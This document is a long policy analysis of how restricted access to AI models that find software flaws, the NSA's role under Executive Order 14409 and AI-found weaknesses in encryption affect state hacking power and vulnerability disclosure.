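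Once NSA staff have the model for defensive work, they have much of what they need for offence, because finding a flaw is the same task whoever owns the system. In Curry's account, the agency moved from its own systems to Microsoft's and then to offensive planning. Every step before the last had a reasonable defensive purpose. Together, these steps leave the capability with one company, the partners it has chosen and the agencies of one or two allied governments.

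The limits Anthropic is known to have sought would not have prevented this. By February its dispute with the Pentagon had narrowed to surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the reported NSA contract protected Americans' data. None of these three limits protects a foreign government's network.

Commercial interests can also influence who gets access. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so when it decides whom to trust with a model, it is often also choosing its customers. A government is an attractive customer and can also restrict a company's products, which makes its requests hard to refuse. Intelligence officials are openly interested in AI's capabilities. CIA director John Ratcliffe has said that it would not be wrong to compare them to "digital nuclear weapons", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

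### Are most holders defenders?

Developers can reply that most of the known holders defend widely used software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix protects a ministry in Beijing as well as a hospital in Ohio, and it deprives the NSA of a possible exploit. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. On this view, trusted access reduces states' hacking power more than it increases it, even if one or two intelligence agencies also have access.

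The published partner names support the first part of this reply. Ten of the 11 outside launch partners make or maintain widely used technology, and the other, JPMorganChase, runs systems that millions of people depend on. The organisations that joined in June fit the same description. OpenAI's named partners mostly sell security products or services.

The organizations named as having access may not be typical, since developers decide which names to publish. Anthropic did not announce the NSA's access, and OpenAI refers only to "the US government". A government could also hire one of OpenAI's partners and receive its findings without appearing on any list, although OpenAI's rules would limit the partner to systems it has permission to test.

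The American agencies with access also fit the reply poorly. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, so one might expect a programme for defenders to include it early. Yet Axios reported on 21 April that the NSA had Mythos and CISA did not. This is weak evidence that anyone preferred spies to defenders, because Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, the administration had been cutting CISA's capacity, and the NSA has defensive duties of its own. Senior NSA officials argued that repairing the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos.

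Most defenders were also still waiting for access. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities. The roughly 200 partners in June were at most about one in a thousand of these, though they included many whose repairs reach the most people.

The number of organisations with access is a poor measure of the power it gives them. A water company can use Mythos to make its own systems safer, whereas the NSA, which already has the staff and secret access it needs, can use what it learns against thousands of foreign networks. One such agency among 200 partners could account for most of the programme's effect on the balance of power between states.

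The partners' repairs reduce that effect only for software that the partners maintain. Chinese and Iranian networks run many Microsoft and Cisco products, but they also use local software that is little known elsewhere. The makers of that software are unlikely to be Glasswing partners, so an agency with Mythos could search it for flaws while its makers had only weaker models.

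## What happens when a signals-intelligence agency sets the threshold?

Since June 2026, the NSA's director has had the power to decide which models cross the US government's own cyber threshold. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it knows better than most companies what a state would value in a model, and its threshold may catch more of the capabilities that matter to state power than company thresholds do. However, the threshold is classified and the NSA benefits from the early access that comes with it, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency slows a model's release to protect the public or to protect its own lead.

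### What the order sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and mostly instructs government departments. Within 30 days they had to strengthen the defence of military, classified and civilian systems and start a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. They also had to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

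The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Pentagon was to act through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the head of CISA. The process must also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities or specify an attacker or a harm, so officials could base the threshold on what a criminal could do with a model, what a foreign agency could do, or what the NSA itself would find useful.

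The director of the NSA makes the final determination. This wording most naturally refers to where the threshold lies, but presumably also covers the designation of individual models. The director must consult the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other Pentagon officials, but none of them has a veto. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, has a say in the overall design, but the order does not require the director to consult it about the threshold.

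The process is voluntary. While a model is still under development, its developer can ask the government whether the model counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, to encourage secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

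The 30 days count back from the release to partners, not from the public release, so the government could be the only outside user for up to a month. Astra took 41 hours to produce a working attack on an up-to-date browser. At that pace, it could attempt 17 such projects in 30 days, one after another, or many more in parallel.

The order calls for appropriate rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. A rule on use could limit the government to testing the model and repairing its own systems. But the order leaves officials and developers to write that rule, and does not itself stop the NSA from using the month to look for flaws in foreign networks.

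The main consequence of a model reaching the NSA's threshold is therefore that the government may get it early, whereas OpenAI has to add safeguards when a model reaches the Critical level in the company's own framework.

Finally, the order specifies that this section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because the government keeps its powers under other laws, which it used later in June to impose export restrictions on Anthropic's newest models.

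### Practice since August

In an Axios article, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the site's co-founder VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

VandeHei names no sources or models and gives no reasons for the rejections. He doesn't mention Executive Order 14409, so the reviews may have taken place under separate arrangements. The developers may have agreed to each delay, which the order allows. But if the administration can reject a model in practice, a voluntary review differs little from a licence, except that the criteria for a licence would normally be public.

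OpenAI gave the US government early access to Astra's strongest cyber functions in September. That fits the order's plan, although it may have been a separate agreement. The intelligence agencies have taken on a larger formal role. The NSA website lists a Super Intelligence Security Center among the agency's cybersecurity bodies. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA, chairs the administration's "SI Force", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

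### The encryption findings

The NSA's involvement in AI research became much more visible in early December, after developers found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

Secure communication online usually begins with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that the security of public-key cryptography depends on an unproven assumption that some mathematical operations are easier to do than to undo. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. A powerful enough quantum computer could undo the operations behind most public-key cryptography now in use, so governments had already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

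AI models had been making progress on such problems for months. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reports that researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards, but independent cryptographers judged it impractical.

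The NSA issued a separate and more serious warning on 2 December. It told operators of national security systems, which include classified networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (press release quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The accompanying guidance tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government hasn't approved for its own use, including some that many websites rely on (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The operators already faced a deadline of 1 January under an existing standard (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

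The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said jointly that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster transition. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

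Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and began adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

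None of these statements identifies the affected algorithms. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that the attack does not need a quantum computer. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve was broken. Cryptographers often call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody can yet carry it out. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, described the move to new encryption as a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

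### The reported pause

Reports of a pause in the companies' research come from unnamed sources, and the companies' joint statement does not mention one. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research.

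Faisal (2026), summarising a New York Times article in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the NSA reportedly wanted any remaining cryptography research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

Reuters went further in a story that The Jerusalem Post also ran, under the title *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Its two sources said that all three companies had paused, with Google's work almost at a standstill since November. One source said Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

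| Claim | Who makes it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and told the government | Anthropic and OpenAI; the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | Yes |
| There is no immediate, widespread threat | The same three government bodies; the companies also see no immediate threat to the public | Yes |
| 256-bit elliptic curves are affected | Valsorda, by inference; Schneier, from an unnamed source | Only as inference and hearsay |
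| The companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | VandeHei | No |
| The government asked for a pause | VandeHei, the New York Times and Reuters | No |
| All three companies paused | Reuters' sources, though VandeHei calls it unclear | No |
| The NSA may require clearances and a first look at findings | Reuters' sources | No |
| The NSA slows some unreleased models | VandeHei | No |

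The request for a pause is probably real, since three news organisations reported it, though they may have relied on some of the same sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to acknowledging the government's role. He told a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to settle how such sensitive work proceeds and "who sees what when". The evidence that the NSA slows or blocks models more generally is weaker, because it comes only from VandeHei.

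### Why codebreaking matters to criminals and states alike

Codebreaking is the clearest case of a capability that is both a misuse risk and a source of state power. A software flaw affects one product, but a mathematical weakness can affect every product that uses the same algorithm, from a bank's website to a foreign ministry's messages. A criminal who could exploit the weakness might impersonate the bank or steal cryptocurrency, while an intelligence agency could read the ministry's messages.

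Codebreaking also avoids several difficulties that limit ordinary hacking. An agency that already intercepts a rival's communications can read them without entering the rival's network, so the rival's security staff have no intruder to find. An agency with enough storage can also keep encrypted information until it is able to decrypt it, which the NSA warned adversaries are already doing.

Suppose a foreign ministry's messages stay sensitive for ten years, and the ministry needs three years to replace its encryption. A message it sends on the last day before the change will stay sensitive for another ten years, so an attack that becomes practical at any time in the next 13 years would expose something useful. The new encryption won't protect messages that a rival has already copied.

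The cost of an attack determines who benefits. If breaking one key takes an enormous amount of computing power, the misuse risk is small because few criminals could pay for it, but a rich state might pay for a valuable target and gain a lot. The developers' cyber thresholds concentrate on intrusions into computer systems, so a model that found such an attack might not reach them. A threshold designed by codebreakers would be more likely to cover it.

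### One agency, two missions

Besides spying on foreign governments, the NSA protects the US government's classified and military systems. The two missions favour the same choice in most decisions under the order. The staff who protect classified networks want to test the strongest models early, and the staff who break into foreign networks want to use them. Both have reasons to prefer a low threshold, which covers more models, and a slow release, which gives American defenders more time and leaves rivals without the model for longer. It is therefore hard to infer the NSA's motives from a cautious decision.

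The two missions conflict when the agency has to decide what to tell the public. A warning about weak encryption helps American companies replace it, but also prompts foreign governments to replace theirs, and the NSA then loses a way to read their messages. The NSA warned the public in December, and according to VandeHei it did so sooner than even the companies had expected. This is good evidence that the protective mission can prevail.

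The timing still gave some governments an advantage. VandeHei traces the private discussions back to the summer, so the US government may have known about the progress months before most others. British officials confirmed on 3 December that an undisclosed discovery existed, but it isn't clear when they learned of it. Withholding the names of the affected algorithms made it harder for criminals to know where to look, and for foreign defenders to know what to replace first.

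Soghoian, an independent security expert, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had been exploiting them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. The NSA says it employs more mathematicians than any other organisation in the United States, but the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. If the agency did know, an earlier warning could have spared companies and governments a rushed and expensive transition.

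America's closest intelligence partners also combine the two missions. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence as the Five Eyes. On 22 June 2026, the leaders of their cybersecurity agencies issued a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform attack and defence within months. They urged organisations to install patches faster, replace outdated systems, limit unnecessary access, prepare for breaches and use AI in their own defences.

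Five of the six signatories lead cybersecurity work within signals-intelligence agencies: the NSA, GCHQ (which includes the National Cyber Security Centre), and the equivalent agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The sixth, the acting director of CISA, came from an agency with no foreign-intelligence mission. The officials described AI as useful to malicious actors, adversaries and defenders. They did not discuss its use in their own agencies' foreign operations, although the NSA had reportedly begun to explore offensive uses of Mythos by then.

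### Arguments for the NSA's role

VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and respond to an encryption crisis. That may be an overstatement when it comes to hacking tests, since Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a body outside the intelligence services can measure hacking ability well. The NSA's advantage in codebreaking is harder to dispute. Few civilian experts could assess how a new mathematical weakness affects classified networks, and fewer could find out whether a rival already knows about it.

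Classified knowledge could also improve the threshold. The NSA knows which parts of an intrusion take its own staff the longest and which foreign defences they find hardest to get past. It could use this knowledge to test for abilities that company thresholds barely cover, such as staying hidden in a network for months. Publishing those tests would show rivals what the NSA finds difficult and let developers adjust a model to score just below the threshold. Some secrecy is therefore reasonable even if the agency's motives are entirely protective.

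The NSA can also act quickly. In December it issued a warning and specific guidance on the same day. According to Soghoian, NIST posted its only statement late the next day, and that statement named no algorithms and seemed to address only Anthropic's published research. He writes that many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, but he found it the most useful source of technical information that week.

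Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide which models are too dangerous to release. Altman made a version of this argument about encryption, where he thinks the government's interest is unusually strong.

### Arguments against

Under the order, a finding that a model is dangerous can also give the NSA early access to it, which creates a conflict of interest. This might make the agency too strict rather than careless, because each extra month before release is another month that the agency has a model its targets lack.

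Outsiders would struggle to notice such a bias, because they can't compare the NSA's threshold with a published standard or check whether the agency treats similar models alike. The people best placed to criticise a decision may also be unable to speak. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know about the December findings have promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Their silence left everyone else to interpret hints and rumours, and bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value.

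Critics also doubt that the NSA can contain the research. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that they object that American rules would give foreign developers an advantage. As Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A clearance requirement could also exclude the companies' foreign researchers from work they started. The US government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and ultimately failed.

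Some experts put the best Chinese models about 90 days, or 13 weeks, behind the American ones. If Anthropic stopped its cryptographic research in October, the pause had lasted between five and nine weeks by 6 December, a large part of that lead. The comparison is rough because the estimate is for general ability, and a Chinese developer could be further ahead or behind in codebreaking. But a pause much longer than the lead would protect only against theft of the American work, not against independent discovery.

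A pause could also widen the gap between the NSA and everyone else. Neither Reuters nor Axios reports whether the agency's own codebreakers stopped. If they continued, perhaps with the companies' findings, the pause stopped the researchers most likely to publish a weakness and left the work to an agency that can benefit from keeping weaknesses secret. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their own testing by arguing that people come to trust cryptography when it survives repeated attempts to break it.

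Developers and researchers have few formal ways to challenge the NSA's judgment. The order lets officials share assessments with them "as appropriate", but it provides no appeal and, under its final section, creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

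## Are the flaws these models find repaired or kept for use?

Software makers repair many of the flaws that AI models find, but much more slowly than the models find them. By 2 November 2026, open-source developers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Intelligence agencies publish very little about the flaws they find, so outsiders can't tell how many they keep.

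### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

Anyone who discovers a zero-day can report it to the software's maker, who can then write a patch for every user. The finder can instead keep the flaw secret and exploit it, or sell it to someone who will. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) explains that governments buy such flaws partly because encryption stops them from reading suspects' phones. A government can't both repair a flaw and go on using it, because the patch also protects its targets.

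In the best-known case of a government keeping a flaw, the NSA reportedly used a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen EternalBlue, the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but many users were slow to install it. Attackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals that May, and in the NotPetya attack in June.

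People who report a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days before publishing the details, or wait until about 45 days after a patch appears. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* shortens the target to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If the person who maintains an open-source program does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and then to publish when the deadline passes. An intelligence agency that keeps a flaw for its own use has no such deadline for making it public.

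### What governments must do with the flaws they find

The US government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, named for the interests, or "equities", that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the rules in November 2017 in response to criticism that serious attacks had exploited flaws the government had withheld, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

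An agency that finds a flaw recommends whether to disclose it. Other interested agencies then have five business days to agree or object, according to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. An Equities Review Board ratifies the agencies' consensus or, if they disagree, takes a vote. Its members come from the NSA, the CIA, the FBI, Homeland Security, the Commerce Department and other agencies, but not from companies. If the board votes for disclosure, the government tells the product's maker within seven business days "when possible", according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017).

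The agencies weigh four groups of considerations:

- defence, including how many people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw;
- the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations;
- the effect on companies;
- the effect on relations with other countries.

The main exception is for flaws supplied by a foreign government or a contractor, because an agreement with that partner can stop the United States from disclosing them. A flaw that NSA staff find with Mythos should go through the process, but one that an ally finds with the same model and shares in confidence might never be reported to the manufacturer.

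The NSA also runs the process's secretariat and has to produce its annual public report. The report for 2023 lists 39 flaws that the government disclosed, including ten that it had considered in earlier years. It doesn't give the number retained, so readers can't tell whether disclosure is the default in practice. Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, was also concerned that the process rests on executive action alone, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). A president can therefore change it without asking Congress.

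AI also creates a problem of scale. Anthropic's 5,087 reports, from about a year of searching, are 130 times the number of flaws the US government disclosed in 2023. If agencies began to find even a tenth as many, a board that considers them one by one would struggle to keep up. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's White House cyber coordinator, and Jason Healey argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the growing number of flaws requires changes to the process.

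Britain's process is similar but stays largely within GCHQ, which published a description of it in 2018. The default is again to disclose flaws, with exceptions that include flaws from partners who refuse disclosure and flaws in software that its maker no longer supports. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee that decides difficult cases, and ministers can get involved in rare ones. This gives a defender the most influence, but within an agency that would also use the flaws. The description doesn't include how often GCHQ keeps them.

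Since September 2021, China has required companies that provide network products there to report vulnerabilities in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also forbid anyone to give an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and the company told the program's maintainers but did not promptly tell the ministry. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company in December 2021.

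Researchers for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with bodies including part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft saw Chinese state groups use more zero-days in the year after the rules took effect, and thought the rules had probably contributed. The timing supports this, but Chinese hackers were also improving for other reasons. The rules could also affect Glasswing, since a partner that sells network products in China may have to tell the Chinese government about a flaw before a patch exists.

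### What happened to the flaws Mythos found

By 22 May, about six weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. The partners have published few details, so it is hard to check how many of these flaws they have repaired.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes more about those results. The May figures come from Anthropic's first progress report and Coopersmith's message *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

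| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, so the true patched share is probably higher than 12%.

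Most of the findings that people have checked are real. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. That figure includes flaws that had already been reported or that the maintainer may see no reason to fix. The models also tend to exaggerate how dangerous the flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

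Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger showed only 202. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without releasing the details, and he rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that the company hasn't altered its account. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, so most of the possible flaws were not in it.

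Anthropic had not yet reported almost 33,000 of the possible flaws. Even if only half are real, that leaves more than 16,000 unreported flaws. The delay comes from the time people need to check each finding, not from any plan to use the flaws in attacks. Users remain exposed in the meantime, and an intelligence agency that stole the list would save a lot of the work of finding flaws itself.

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to The CyberWire, Mozilla considers the model as capable as an elite human researcher, but says people could have found every flaw with enough time. In *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance objects that only three of the 271 warranted an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence that the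 rest were harmless, because Mozilla often groups many flaws found by its own developers under a single entry.

The results for curl, a program that transfers data for a vast number of other products, were much less impressive. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, judged that one was real, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the results were no more advanced than those of existing tools, according to Resilient Cyber. Curl has only 178,000 lines of code, which people have searched for flaws for many years, while a browser is far larger and changes constantly.

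The main difficulty now is the amount of work repairs take. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, who were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people, have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies that repair their own code move faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. As of May, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

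Users then have to install the patches. Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Attackers can also use each patch to find the flaw it fixes. Schneier (2026) thinks AI can turn a patch into an exploit so quickly that users need to install the patch immediately, and the Russian-speaking group that Google exposed in November attacked this way. Hospitals and factories often can't install patches that quickly because they have to test them first.

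### Does the federal clearinghouse work?

Executive Order 14409 required a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and repairing flaws. The administration launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with help from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Gold Eagle receives reports of flaws through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which uses automation and AI to analyse and rank them. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws to fix first and help fix them. Gold Eagle also searches for flaws itself, using models including Mythos, according to a White House official in CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. But it mainly coordinates the work and can't order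 companies to repair anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear how useful the programme would be. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, said it could help by checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected. Dan Lorenc, head of the software-security firm Chainguard, thought government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they could do about it. The government also knows more than most companies about which targets foreign hackers prefer, so it can suggest which flaws to fix first.

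The same experts were sceptical of the plan to coordinate searches. Researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they like, and most will report to the maker first. Moussouris also said that the Carnegie Mellon team lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that a central body can't set one order of repairs that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Alex Stamos, a security executive, would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already assigned to warn people about vulnerabilities.

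Moussouris urged the government to record how quickly organisations repaired flaws before Gold Eagle began, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the programme had helped. Comparing repair speeds before and after it began would be the best test. The programme's early claims to have received reports and ranked patches show only that it was operating.

A central store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target for hackers, who could steal in one place details otherwise spread across hundreds of organisations. It would also be useful to the NSA, whose director helped set up the clearinghouse under the order. The order does not forbid agencies from using the reports in their own operations, and it sets no deadline for passing a flaw on to the maker. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, criticised the order for not specifying how flaws found by machines would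 reach defenders. Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary, unlike reporting to the Chinese ministry, so a finder who distrusts the government can report a flaw directly to the maker.

### How long does a secret flaw last?

A flaw that an agency keeps stays useful only until someone else finds it and the maker repairs it. In 2017, RAND studied more than 200 zero-days and their exploits, which lasted 6.9 years on average, and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days each year. Another 2017 study, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public reports on browsers and other common software and found that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The estimates differ partly because many people search popular software at once, while agencies may choose flaws that others are unlikely to find.

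Both estimates come from a period when people did most of the searching. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes the change since then as a move from sparse to dense sampling. Human researchers could examine only small parts of a large program, so two of them seldom found the same flaw. If many people run similar models over all the code, they will find the same flaws more often.

Newer evidence, though thin, points the same way. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 were among the 202 that the ledger then listed as fixed, others had patched about 9% of the fixed flaws before Anthropic reported them, after months rather than a full year. This may overstate the rate, because a flaw already patched can appear in the public ledger sooner. VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, gives an example involving OpenSSL, which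 encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The security firm AISLE found a flaw in it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same one.

Suppose an agency keeps 100 flaws secret. Each year, others find a fixed fraction, such as 50%, of those still secret, and the makers repair them. The 50% rate illustrates what widespread AI searching might do, but is not an estimate.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Still secret after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
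|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND, 2017) | 94 | 89 | 75 |
| 20% (upper estimate by Herr and colleagues, 2017) | 80 | 64 | 33 |
| 50% (illustration) | 50 | 25 | 3 |

The difference matters most for plans that take years, such as preparing to disable a power grid in a future war. At 5.7%, a particular flaw would have about a 75% chance of surviving five years. At 50%, the chance falls to 3%, so an agency would need several ways in or would have to replace its tools regularly.

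But AI also helps the agency find new flaws. If it adds a fixed number each year, its stock eventually settles at that number divided by the rediscovery rate. To keep 100 flaws, it needs 5.7 new ones a year at a rediscovery rate of 5.7%, and 50 at a rate of 50%. If the rate rose to 50% but AI let the agency find ten times as many flaws as before, or 57 a year, the stock would settle at 114, slightly more than before. AI could therefore shorten the life of each flaw without reducing the total. This would favour agencies with the best models and enough staff to keep building exploits, and hurt those that buy a few expensive exploits and expect to use them for years.

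The simple calculation assumes that new flaws never become harder to find. Ofonagoro reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green thinks the supply could shrink if software makers keep using AI to find and patch flaws before attackers can use them. Schneier expects discoveries to rise and then fall as the models run out of flaws to find, but he doesn't know when. Chauvin also expects defenders to benefit in the end, after slow patching makes 2026 and 2027 difficult. But software makers keep writing new code, and owners keep using old machines for years, so some usable flaws will remain even if the best-maintained programs have very few.

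The example also assumes that every rediscovered flaw gets repaired, but the second finder might be a criminal or a rival agency that also keeps it secret. The flaw then stays open, and the agency that chose not to report it has left its own citizens exposed to the other finder. A higher rediscovery rate is therefore a reason to disclose more flaws, since each secret is worth less to its holder and more likely to be known to someone else. The American process already requires agencies to consider how likely others are to find a flaw, so a board that relied on estimates from 2017 would probably keep too many flaws secret.

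### When restricted access helps defenders

Withholding a model helps defenders most when the software's makers get it early, have enough people to write patches, and can persuade users to install them before attackers get a similar model. An article in Lawfare defends managed access by arguing that AI might otherwise find flaws faster than people can repair them. Firefox comes close to meeting these conditions because Mozilla had the model early, employs engineers who know the code, and can send updates directly to users.

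Restricted access helps a state stockpile flaws when its intelligence agency gets the model before software makers do. Suppose the agency gets it 30 days earlier and finds a flaw on the first day. The software's maker finds the same flaw on its own first day with the model, takes two weeks to write a patch, and waits another 30 days for most users to install it. The agency could use the flaw against most targets for about 74 days, compared with 44 if both had received the model on the same day.

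Even this assumes that the maker works unusually fast. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported have no known patch, and the makers of little-known foreign software may not have the model at all. The agency could then use the flaw for years, particularly if its review board agreed to keep it secret. Disclosure rules therefore affect the balance as much as who gets the model. If the agency had to report what it found within a week, its early access would help the maker start on a patch more than three weeks before receiving the model.

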